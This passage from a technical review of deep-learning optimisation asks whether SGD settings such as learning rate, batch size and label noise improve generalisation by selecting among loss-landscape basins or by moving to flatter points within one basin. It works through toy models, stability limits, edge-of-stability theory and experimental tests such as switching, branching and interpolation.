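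The long-run odds of the weights being in each basin may never apply to a real network. Jastrzębski and colleagues say that their result requires exponentially long training and that its assumptions are too restrictive to carry over directly to practice. Basin selection depends on whether the weights cross between basins in the time available, and on how the settings affect which basin they are in when crossing stops.

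### Looking for crossings during training

Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, looked for barriers between successive steps by measuring the training loss at 10 points on the line between the old and new weights after each update. They counted a crossing if any point had a higher loss than both ends. On CIFAR-10, with 450 updates per epoch, neither a VGG-11 nor a ResNet-56 network crossed any barriers in epochs 1 and 10. VGG-11 crossed five in epoch 25 and 13 in epoch 100, while ResNet-56 crossed two in epoch 25 and 23 in epoch 100. For VGG-11, the barriers it crossed late in training were very low compared with the loss at the time.

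A simple version of basin selection predicts nearly the opposite, because the crossings should come early. Xing and colleagues explain that the weights bounce between the walls of a valley, well above its floor, and so pass over the floor's many rises and dips. A high learning rate keeps them high, and small batches help them travel further. In this account a run can still choose among basins, but it does so by passing above them before settling into one, rather than by climbing out of one and into the next. The escape formulas describe weights that have already settled near a minimum, so they fit this part of training poorly. The test may also miss some crossings, because when a step spans a steep valley, the high walls on both sides can hide a low ridge that the step also crosses.

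Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At chosen times they copied the weights and continued training the copy with gradient descent on the whole training set. Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, so the copy goes down into the valley below it. They take its endpoint to identify the valley that SGD was in when they made the copy.

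Copies made later ended at flatter solutions with lower test loss. Yang and colleagues define flatness from the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian:

F = (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₁₀)^(−1/10)

If all ten eigenvalues were 4, F would be 0.25. Averaged over 20 repeats, flatness rose and test loss fell with later copying times, and then both changed much less. They interpret the early improvement as SGD hopping from sharper valleys to flatter ones, and the levelling off as the end of the hopping.

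To find when the hopping ends, they compared the mistakes that the copies made on test images. The similarity of two copies is the number of images that both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If each copy misclassifies 100 images and they share 80 of these, the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. Unlike a comparison of weights, this measure doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. The freezing time is the earliest time after which the similarity between all the copies exceeds a chosen threshold. With most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

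Yang and colleagues then varied the noise by using learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, a 2,500-fold range in η/B. They ran each combination 20 times from the same starting weights. Stronger noise delayed freezing, with time again measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. It also spread the endpoints of the 20 runs further apart and made them flatter on average. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found a similar early window by a different method. Changing a single weight at the start of training put a barrier between two otherwise identical runs, but the same change later did not.

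The grid is the most direct evidence that optimiser settings influence which solution a run reaches, but it does not show that the solutions lie in different basins. The full-batch continuation identifies a basin of attraction, and weights can move between basins of attraction without crossing a barrier, as in the earlier example with the loss ½(uv − 1)². Later copies would therefore also end at flatter points if the run were drifting towards them along the floor of a single valley.

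Comparing mistakes rules out some of these cases, because networks that differ only by rescaling make the same mistakes. But in the example of a model that adds its two weighted inputs, the solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0) make different predictions even though no barrier separates them. Yang and colleagues found barriers between the endpoints of separate SGD runs from the same starting weights, which shows that the landscape has several basins but not that one run moves between them. A stronger test would measure the loss barriers between the successive copies themselves.

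The effect on test accuracy is also small, because MNIST is an easy task and accuracy hardly varied across the grid. Yang and colleagues therefore report the best accuracy among the 20 runs, which improved with noise. But the best of 20 tends to improve whenever results become more spread out, even if the average stays the same. An engineer who trains one network gets a typical result, so the average matters more to them. Yang and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but their main experiments use MNIST.

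Weight rescaling accounts for part of the measured flatness. The network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so it has the rescaling symmetry described earlier. Rescaling its weights in this way changes the Hessian without changing any prediction. Flatness grew even during the noiseless continuations, and Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to rescaling. They argue that rescaling affects all the copies in a similar way, so the order of the endpoints is still meaningful. That is plausible, but a larger F is not by itself evidence that a solution generalises better.

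### A model with two valleys

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a landscape that has only two coordinates. The coordinate y measures progress through training, and x is the position across two valleys separated by a ridge at x = 0. The loss is

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁)/f₁ for x ≥ 0

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂)/f₂ for x < 0

The right valley has its lowest point at x = g₁/2, where the curvature is 2/f₁ and the depth below the ridge is g₁²/(4f₁). The left valley has the same form with g₂ and f₂. In the model, both valleys have the same depth, so they differ only in flatness. The flatness ratio γ = f₁/f₂ is greater than 1, so the right valley is flatter. When γ = 4, its curvature is a quarter of the left valley's, and its lowest point is twice as far from the ridge.

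The strength of the noise follows the curvature. In each valley it is D = 2Δ/f, where Δ is the learning rate times a noise strength that falls as the batch size rises. With γ = 4, the noise in the flatter valley is a quarter as strong, so weights that arrive there find it harder to leave. The average time for the weights to travel from the bottom of a valley to the ridge is approximately

(π/2) × f × erfi(√(barrier height / D))

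where erfi is the imaginary error function, which grows very fast for large inputs.

If the noise had the same strength in both valleys, the erfi terms would be equal. The times would differ only by the factor f, and the weights would spend four times as long in the flatter valley. The probability of finding them there would be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium value. For the same valleys, the formula from Jastrzębski and colleagues gives odds of √4 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. The results differ because the calculation of 0.8 treats every arrival at the ridge as a crossing, although the weights can fall back. The loss falls away from the ridge twice as steeply on the sharper side, so weights at the top are twice as likely to go down that side. This halves the odds, from 4:1 to 2:1. The same correction halves the odds for SGD noise below, but does not change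 the direction of the effect.

SGD noise adds to the preference for the flatter valley. Let z be the barrier height divided by the noise strength in the sharper valley. In the flatter valley, where the noise is a quarter as strong, the same ratio is 4z. For γ = 4, the probability of being in the flatter valley is

P = 1 / (1 + ¼ × erfi(√z) / erfi(2√z))

When the barrier is large compared with the noise, this is approximately

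P ≈ 1 / (1 + ½ × e^(−3z))

| Barrier ÷ noise in the sharper valley (z) | Formula with erfi | Exponential approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The approximation and the fuller formula agree when the barrier is at least as large as the noise, and differ when it is smaller. As z approaches zero, the approximation falls to 0.67, below the equilibrium value of 0.8, which contradicts the claim that SGD noise favours the flatter valley. The fuller formula is also unreliable there, since its derivation assumes that escapes are rare.

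In the table, stronger noise means a smaller z and therefore a weaker preference for the flatter valley, but in the experiments stronger noise gave flatter solutions. Yang and colleagues explain this by when the weights stop crossing between valleys. As y grows, the barrier rises and both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise inside them. Crossings become rarer and then stop, leaving the weights in whichever valley they occupy. With stronger noise, crossings continue for longer, so the barrier is higher when they stop. The barrier's growth up to that point outweighs the direct effect of the noise.

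In their approximation, freezing happens when e^(−z) has fallen to a constant divided by √Δ, so doubling the noise raises z at freezing by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. If a run freezes at z = 1, the probability of the flatter valley is 0.976, and doubling the noise raises it to 0.991. The approximation is less reliable for a flatness ratio of 4, because it assumes that the barrier is large compared with the noise and that the weights leave the two valleys at comparable rates. At z = 1 they already leave the flatter valley only about one-fortieth as often as the sharper one. The assumptions fit better when the valleys are almost equally flat. Simulations of the full model, with 2,000 runs per setting, do not depend on the approximation and also show later freezing and more runs in the flatter valley as the noise increases.

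In the model, noise can select a flatter basin even when the weights could stay stably in either one. This differs from linear stability, where a high learning rate makes it impossible to stay in the sharp minimum. The model does not show that real networks work this way, because the rising barrier and flattening valleys are built into it. Yang and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat learning-rate and batch-size schedules as ways to control when a run commits to a basin. If they are right, strong noise should change which basin the run ends in only if it comes before freezing.

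## How an optimiser moves to flatter points within one basin

The weights can converge within a basin without crossing a barrier, but they must keep moving after the training loss has come close to zero. They usually have room to move, because the minima of an overparameterised network are seldom isolated points. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) count the dimensions of the set of minima in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. A network with D weights and one output must satisfy n equations to fit n training examples exactly. If the equations are independent, the solutions form a smooth surface with D − n dimensions. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² has two weights and one training example, and its solutions form two separate curves. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the surface has 950,000 dimensions, and it may also consist of several separate pieces.

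Li and colleagues also argue that movement along this surface must matter, at least when the learning rate η is low. They cite evidence that a low rate can generalise as well as a high one if training lasts longer. Jumps between basins cannot explain this, because under general conditions the number of steps they need grows at least as fast as e^(1/η), which is about 10⁴³ at η = 0.01, leaving out constants. The argument gives little evidence about high learning rates, where jumps could be much more frequent.

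### Minima where gradient descent cannot stay

Near a minimum w*, the loss is approximately quadratic and its gradient is H(w − w*), where H is the Hessian. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

w(t+1) − w* = (I − ηH)(w(t) − w*)

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is zero, the distance stays the same. If λ is between 0 and 1/η, the weights approach the minimum from one side. Between 1/η and 2/η, they overshoot but land closer each time. Above 2/η, they overshoot and land further away each time. Gradient descent can therefore stay near a minimum only if the sharpness is at most 2/η, which is called the linear stability condition.

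The two-weight example shows what happens when a minimum fails the test. Let r = uv − 1 be the error in the product. One step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. When these are squared and subtracted, the terms in 2ηruv cancel, which leaves

new (u² − v²) = (u² − v²) × (1 − η²r²)

Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, as shown earlier, but a finite step shrinks it when η|r| is below 1. The shrinkage depends on r², so it is negligible when the network fits well and noticeable when the weights oscillate widely.

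The run starts at (2.9, 0.345), where uv = 1.0005, so the weights are almost exactly on the zero-loss curve. The sharpness there is about 8.53. With η = 0.25 the limit is 2/0.25 = 8, so the minimum is slightly too sharp for this step size. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the zero-loss point with the same u² − v², which is where gradient flow would go from the current weights.

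| Step | uv | Training loss | Sharpness of the matching minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0005 | 0.0000001 | 8.53 |
| 40 | 1.071 | 0.0025 | 8.52 |
| 50 | 1.227 | 0.026 | 8.43 |
| 59 | 0.595 | 0.082 | 7.96 |
| 70 | 1.153 | 0.012 | 7.47 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 0.000001 | 7.43 |

For the first 40 steps, each step multiplies the error by about −1.13, so the product uv jumps from one side of 1 to the other and moves further away each time. These swings are still too small to change the sharpness much. Around step 59, uv is alternating between about 0.6 and 1.4, and each step removes about 1% of u² − v². The sharpness then drops below the limit of 8 and the swings start to die out. They continue to lower the sharpness as they shrink, so the weights settle at about (2.70, 0.37) with a sharpness of 7.43, roughly as far below the limit as the run started above it.

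With η = 0.01, the sharpness limit 2/η is 200. The error shrinks by about 8.5% at each step, and the weights stay at a sharpness of 8.53.

The run with η = 0.25 never left its basin. Both weights stayed positive, and the barrier on the straight line between the first and last points is less than one millionth, even though the training loss rose from almost zero to 0.08 during the run. A temporary rise in training loss therefore does not show that the weights crossed into another basin.

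The move had no effect on test error because all points on the curve compute the same function. In a larger network, neighbouring solutions can compute different functions, so a move towards lower sharpness can make the predictions better or worse.

*Rod Flow* (2026) describes the same behaviour with a different loss, √(1 + (xy)²), whose minima lie along the two axes and become sharper further from the origin. If gradient descent reaches a minimum that is too sharp, it bounces until the sharpness falls to the limit, whereas gradient flow stops at the minimum however sharp it is.

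### How batch size enters the limit

Gradient noise makes the condition stricter. In 2022, *The alignment property of SGD noise* derived a limit for SGD with squared loss, for networks that can fit every example. The expected loss after a step has one part from the full gradient and one from the noise, and neither part is negative. Dropping the first part gives

expected loss after the step ≥ (η²μ₀‖H‖² / B) × expected loss before it

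Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The number μ₀ is a lower bound on how strongly the noise concentrates in the steep directions, relative to the size of the loss. If the multiplier exceeds 1, the loss grows exponentially and SGD leaves the minimum. A minimum where SGD can stay must therefore satisfy

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η) × √(B/μ₀)

Suppose that a minimum has 100 steep directions, each with curvature 10, that η = 0.1, and that μ₀ = 1. Gradient descent can stay there because each curvature is below its limit of 2/0.1 = 20. SGD's limit applies to the Frobenius norm, which is √(100 × 10²) = 100. With a batch size of 25, the limit is 50, so the expected loss at least quadruples with every step. With a batch size of 400, the limit is 200, and the norm is within it. Many moderately steep directions can thus make a minimum unstable for small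 batches even when none is steep enough to make gradient descent unstable.

The noise in this theory grows with the loss, so when a noisy step carries the weights up the wall of the basin, the next step is noisier. If the noise had a fixed maximum size, the expected loss could grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. In practice, μ₀ is close to 1. For a convolutional network, the measured alignment fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 when the network became more than 100 times larger. For VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, the Frobenius norm of the final Hessian was below the limit and, for VGG-16 and VGG-19, close to it. The limit was tighter for small batches, as expected, because the derivation keeps only the noise.

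Linear stability rules out some minima as endpoints of training, but it does not determine where the weights go next. In the experiments, SGD started at a minimum found by gradient descent and climbed to a region of high loss. From there the weights could return to the same basin or enter another, so the bound is compatible with both explanations. The two-weight run returned to the same curve. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that SAM, switched on late in training, leaves the minimum found by SGD but stays in the same valley.

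The loss function also matters. Squared loss stays curved at a perfect fit, whereas logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, flattens as the network becomes more confident. Qiao and Wang (2025) proved in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that a small network can fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, at a point of arbitrarily low sharpness if its outputs are large enough. The stability limit therefore cannot rule out such solutions at any learning rate.

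### Drift along the set of minima

If the noise never stops, the weights can still leave a minimum that satisfies the stability condition. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studied SGD with label noise, which adds a new random error to the correct answer at every step.

In the two-weight example, suppose the answer is 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. The rule for u² − v² is as before, except that the error is now uv − 1.5 or uv − 0.5. Even at a perfect fit, the squared error is 0.25, so every step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − 0.25η², whether it raises or lowers uv. With η = 0.01, u² − v² shrinks by 0.0025% per step and halves in about 27,000 steps. By then the sharpness has fallen from 8.53 to about 4.6, and the weights continue to drift towards (1, 1), where it is 2. Without label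 noise, training at the same learning rate ended at a sharpness of 8.53.

Larger networks drift for the same reason. The noise gives the weights a small average push towards places where the walls are less steep, as in the experiment by Di Carlo and colleagues, and the push accumulates because nothing opposes it along the floor. Blanc and colleagues describe two phases. Training first brings the loss close to zero, then moves slowly among the solutions that fit the data, reducing the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training examples. For the two-weight network, this quantity equals u² + v², the sharpness.

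Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result from small movements near one minimum to a whole run. They proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of L + λR, where

λ = ησ²/B

R = −(1/2η) × Σ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

Here σ is the size of the label noise, and the sum is over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian. The strength of the preference for flat points, λ, is proportional to the noise scale η/B, so a tenfold increase in batch size weakens it tenfold. The learning rate also affects R, and high learning rates penalise the steepest directions disproportionately. When η is very small, each eigenvalue contributes λᵢ/4. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 2 contributes 0.53, close to the 0.5 given by λᵢ/4, but an eigenvalue of 18, near the stability limit of 20, contributes 11.5 instead of 4.5.

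Li and colleagues analysed more general noise in the limit of very small learning rates η. Over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², the weights move randomly along the surface of minima, with a systematic drift that depends on the kind of noise. With label noise, the random part vanishes and the weights drift steadily towards a lower sum of Hessian eigenvalues. Halving the learning rate makes this drift take about four times as many steps, whereas the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with 1/η.

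Drift can lower test error when the solutions on the surface compute different functions. Blanc and colleagues trained a model to recover an unknown 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. The test error also fell to zero with the noise, though much more slowly, but stayed high without it.

Li and colleagues proved a similar advantage for a model that is linear in its inputs but has more weights than it needs. When only κ of the d inputs affect the answer, SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, from almost any starting point, whereas gradient descent that starts from very large weights needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs and 100 examples, the expected test loss of gradient descent from such a start is at least 99% of the loss from always predicting zero.

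Damian and colleagues tested label noise on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They started from two solutions that fit all the training images but generalised poorly. Full-batch gradient descent had produced one, with 76% test accuracy. Training on random labels and then on the correct ones had produced the other, with 48%. They then trained from each solution with a batch size of 256 and a 20% chance of flipping each label. From the 76% solution, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the 48% solution it came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues fell. This is good evidence that label noise added late in training can improve a poor solution, but weaker evidence for drift within a basin, because accuracy and curvature do not show whether a barrier separates the starting and final networks.

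Ordinary SGD may not drift in this way, because once a network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero and the noise between batches disappears. Damian and colleagues point out that mini-batch SGD stays stuck if it starts at such a point. Blanc and colleagues suggest that hard-to-fit data could sustain the noise without added label errors, since label noise is equivalent to training on copies of each example with conflicting labels. The theory therefore applies most directly to runs where the training loss stays above zero for a long time.

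### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can move towards flatter points without noise. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that, under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness of a network tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. The linear analysis above predicts that the weights will diverge when the sharpness passes 2/η, and for some years nobody could explain why they do not.

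Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give the current account. Suppose that the weights are swinging across a valley in its steepest direction q, at a distance x from the centre w. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w + xq) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSq + ½x²∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness. The middle term makes the weights swing back and forth, and it averages out because x is positive as often as it is negative. The last term does not average out, because x² is always positive. A step against the gradient therefore also lowers the sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the swing. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the swings grow until they bring it down again, and then they shrink. The two-weight run went through one such cycle. It stopped afterwards because the loss was already near zero, so nothing pushed the sharpness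 back up. In an ordinary run, the pull towards lower loss keeps raising the sharpness and the cycle repeats.

The central flow is a smooth curve that follows the average position of the weights and leaves out the swings:

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the flow is ordinary gradient flow. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value that exactly cancels any further rise. The result is gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

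*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives a model in which the balance is easy to calculate. The loss is approximately ½yx² − εy, where ε is small, x is the position across a valley and y is the position along it. The sharpness on the valley floor equals y, and the term −εy pulls the weights towards larger y. With η = 0.3, y rises until it reaches 2/0.3, or about 6.67. There the upward pull ε has to equal ½σ², where σ is the typical swing across the valley, so σ² = 2ε. If ε = 0.01, σ is √0.02, or about 0.14. In Berthier's analysis, the weights swing at every step, the cycles of rising and falling sharpness take on the order of 1/√ε = 10 steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε = 100 steps.

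Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real training in several architectures. In one run, they trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, which gives a sharpness limit of 200. The sharpness reached this limit around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the weights throughout and predicted the size of the swings. Gradient flow moved steadily away from the weights after the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow is less accurate at very high learning rates, and large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate, especially with cross-entropy.

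The derivation of the central flow is also informal. Berthier recovers the flow as the limit of gradient descent in very steep valleys, but does not prove the result, and describes artificial cases in which the flow fails. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the swings its own equation, so that the size lags behind the sharpness. This reproduces the initial overshoot that the central flow leaves out, like the fall to 7.43 in the two-weight example.

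In this account, the learning rate η sets both the speed of training and the boundary of the region that training can use, which lies where sharpness reaches 2/η. Two runs from the same starting point follow nearly the same path until the run with the higher rate reaches its boundary, which is at a lower sharpness. That run then moves along its boundary while the other continues to sharper points.

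Cohen and colleagues also proved that the loss never rises along a central flow. Each run therefore stays near a path without a barrier, even when its measured loss jumps, which is consistent with each run converging within a basin. The two runs could still end in different basins, because their paths separate at the boundary and a barrier could lie between the endpoints. Cohen and colleagues leave generalisation aside because the best test accuracy usually also requires small batches.

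With small batches, the sharpness of the full training loss levels off below 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that Batch Sharpness settles at 2/η instead. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. It is generally larger than the full-loss sharpness, which therefore stays lower.

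Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived the size of the gap. Let α be the rate at which training pushes the sharpness up and β the strength with which the swings push it down. The two balance when the average squared swing is 2α/β. Noise with variance σ² in the steepest direction adds η²σ² to the squared swing at each step. For the swing to stay at its balanced size, the rest of the dynamics must shrink it, which happens only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Solving for the difference gives

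gap = ηβσ² / 4α

The variance σ² is proportional to 1/B, so halving the batch size doubles the gap if α and β stay the same. If the limit is 200 and the sharpness settles at 180 with a batch size of 64, the formula predicts 160 with a batch size of 32. Liao and colleagues report that predicted and measured gaps agreed for several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, but real runs often have several. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) also derives a downward shift from batch noise, using equations for the average and spread of the weights. A smaller batch can therefore lead to a flatter point without the weights crossing a barrier.

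### Learning-rate decay with only one minimum

All these mechanisms move the optimiser towards lower sharpness. In Nakkiran's convex problem, the sharpness is the same everywhere, so the learning-rate schedule must change the outcome in some other way. As before, a and b are the remaining errors in the two weights. The training loss is ⅔a² + ⅓b², and the loss on new data is ½a² + ½b². One step of gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 4η/3 and b by 1 − 2η/3.

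Training starts at a = b = 1 and stops when the training loss reaches 0.01. With a very small learning rate, a falls exactly as fast as b². Nakkiran's high rate is η = 1.5, exactly at the stability limit of 2 divided by the sharpness (4/3). Each step at this rate multiplies a by −1 and b by 0, so the second weight is correct after one step, while the first makes no progress until the rate falls.

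| Schedule | a² at the end | b² at the end | Training loss | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low rate throughout | 0.0008 | 0.0284 | 0.01 | 0.0146 |
| η = 1.5, then a very low rate | 0.0150 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

The high rate is useful only if it is lowered later, since the training loss would never fall below ⅔ with η = 1.5 throughout. The benefit also depends on stopping early. If the runs stop at a training loss of 0.0001, the low rate still gives about twice the loss on new data that the high rate gives when lowered later, but the difference is less than 0.0001. Nakkiran argues that early stopping is realistic for classifiers, because cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights when a network can fit all its labels, so every run has to stop at some small positive loss.

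The advantage depends on which examples the training set contains. If all three are of the same kind, which happens in a quarter of draws, both schedules give the same result. The advantage can also reverse. If nine in ten new examples bear on the first weight, the loss on new data is 0.9a² + 0.1b². For a training loss of ε, this loss is 1.35ε if all the error is in a and 0.3ε if it is all in b, so the run with the low rate throughout generalises better.

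## Experiments that tell the two explanations apart

When a change of batch size, learning rate or optimiser lowers the test error, researchers can test which explanation applies by changing settings partway through training, continuing to train copies of a half-trained network, and looking for barriers between the resulting networks. Most of this work uses the straight-path definition of a basin.

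### Five procedures

A switching experiment trains a network with one setting up to a chosen step and with another from then on. Suppose setting A throughout gives a test error of 8% and setting B throughout gives 10%. Two more runs switch settings at step k, one from A to B and the other from B to A. All four runs have the same starting weights and number of steps. If the run that starts with A ends near 8%, the early setting decided the outcome, and if it ends near 10%, the late setting did. Repeating the experiment with other values of k shows when the setting matters.

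A branching experiment trains one network to step k, copies it, and trains the copies separately from there. The copies may have different settings, or the same settings with the training examples in a different random order. *Flat oceans* (2026) copies the optimiser's stored quantities as well as the weights. This matters for Adam, because a copy without the record of past gradients would take different steps from the start.

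Interpolation tests for a barrier on the straight line between two trained networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured classification error instead of loss at 30 evenly spaced points on this line, and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

In interpolation after permutation alignment, the researcher reorders one network's hidden units to match the other's before interpolating between them. If the barrier disappears, only the order of the units separated the two networks. If it remains, the networks may be in different basins, or the search for a matching order may have missed a good one.

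Comparing mistakes requires no line between the weights, as with the overlap in errors that Yang and colleagues measured on MNIST. Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, counted the test images to which two networks give different labels. They divided this number by the number expected if the networks made independent errors. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and C classes, with wrong answers spread evenly over the classes, the expected share is

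p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) + p₁p₂(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two networks with 10% error on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if their errors were independent. If they actually disagree on 9.4%, their distance is about 0.5.

The two explanations predict different results for these tests:

| Test | Basin selection | Convergence within a basin |
|---|---|---|
| A early, then B | Test error near that of A throughout | Test error near that of B throughout |
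| B early, then A | Test error near that of B throughout | Test error near that of A throughout |
| Moving the switch later | A large effect at first, then almost none | Test error changes smoothly with the switching time |
| Straight line between an A run and a B run | Barrier | No barrier |
| The same line after alignment | Barrier remains | No barrier |
| Copies of a late checkpoint, continued with A and with B | Nearly equal test error | Different test error, no barrier |

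The predictions for convergence within a basin assume that enough steps remain after the switch for the weights to move. The smooth curve also doesn't rule out jumps in individual runs. If each of 20 runs jumps from 10% to 8% at a different switching time, their average still changes smoothly, so the individual runs have to be plotted too.

### What can mislead

A large-batch run can appear to commit to a basin later than a small-batch run when training is measured in epochs. With 50,000 training images, a switch at epoch 5 comes after about 1,950 steps at a batch size of 128, but after only 245 at a batch size of 1,024. If the switch changes the outcome of only the large-batch run, the reason may be that this run had taken fewer steps.

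The learning-rate schedule can hide the effect of a late switch. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.1 for 80 epochs, 0.01 for the next 40 and 0.001 for the last 40. The learning rate summed over epochs, a rough measure of how far the weights can move, is 8, 0.4 and 0.04 in the three periods. A switch at epoch 80 comes halfway through training, but only 5% of this total remains. The switch would probably have little effect under either explanation, and an experimenter could mistake this for evidence of basin selection.

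Restarting the schedule after the switch avoids this problem, but the higher learning rate can make the current minimum unstable and push the weights out of their basin. A late switch that lowers test error is therefore evidence for convergence within a basin only if there is no barrier between the networks trained with and without the switch.

Aligning networks removes some of the misleading barriers between reordered copies of a solution, but averaging the aligned networks can create a new one. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, calculated that if two matched hidden units have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. Typical matched units had a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging leaves about 70% of the variance in the first layer, and the reduction compounds in later layers. In the last layers of an averaged VGG or ResNet-50,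 the variance had fallen more than tenfold, so the network's activations barely differed between inputs.

Jordan and colleagues rescaled the hidden units to restore their variance. This reduced the barrier between aligned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 1.5 percentage points, and the barrier between aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet from 76 points to 20. But the rescaled network is no longer exactly on the straight line between the original two, so a low barrier after rescaling is stronger evidence that the two networks learned similar features than that an optimiser could have moved from one to the other.

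Most image classifiers in these studies use batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each hidden unit's output to a standard mean and variance. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, and the network stores running averages of them for use after training. The stored averages suit the trained weights but are wrong for the points in between, so the experimenter has to recompute them from training data at every point on the line. Otherwise interpolation can show a barrier that the optimiser would never have met, because training does not use the stored averages.

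Batch normalisation also makes the length of the weights feeding a hidden unit irrelevant, since doubling them leaves the normalised output unchanged. If these weights are much longer in one network than in another, their direction changes mostly near the network with the shorter weights as we move along the straight line between the two. Suppose one unit's weights have length 1 in the first network and length 10 in the second, and point in perpendicular directions. The two contribute equally 1/11, or about 9%, of the way along the line. A quarter of the way along, the direction is already within 17 degrees of the second network's. A test at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% would therefore miss a narrow barrier near 9%. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses those five points to compare two ways of further training a language model, and finds no drop in accuracy between them. The two solutions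 may well share a basin, but a finer grid would be a better test.

The result also depends on whether the barrier is measured in loss or accuracy. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds that averaging two very wide networks can preserve accuracy while raising the loss, because the averaged network still tends to pick the right class but with the wrong confidence. Rescaling its outputs by one constant brings the loss barrier close to zero. Accuracy also stayed high after the hidden units were randomly reordered, which is another reason to distrust a zero barrier between very wide networks.

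### When the basin becomes fixed

Frankle and colleagues used branching to find out how long the random order of the data can still change the basin. They trained a network to step k, made two copies, and finished training each with its own data order and its own random shifts and flips of the images. Each result is an average over nine combinations of starting weights and data order. When they made the copies before any training, only a small network on MNIST passed the test. For all the others, the error along the line rose to that of random guessing. Copies made later ended in one basin:

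| Network and data | Copies share a basin from | Share of training completed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | About 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | About 33% | 22% |

These figures measure error on test images. On the training images, the ImageNet barriers were slightly higher, so ResNet-50 passed the test only at a later copying time, and Inception-v3 did not pass it at any copying time tried.

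Copies made later in training also have less training left in which to separate. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule for each copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and trained it for a full-length run, no matter how late they had made it. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

The basin became fixed long before training ended, and the networks still moved a long way within it. Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 ended up separated by more than half the distance that a full run travels from its starting weights. The same was true of VGG-16 copied at step 1,000. Convergence within a basin can therefore involve more than small adjustments near the end of training.

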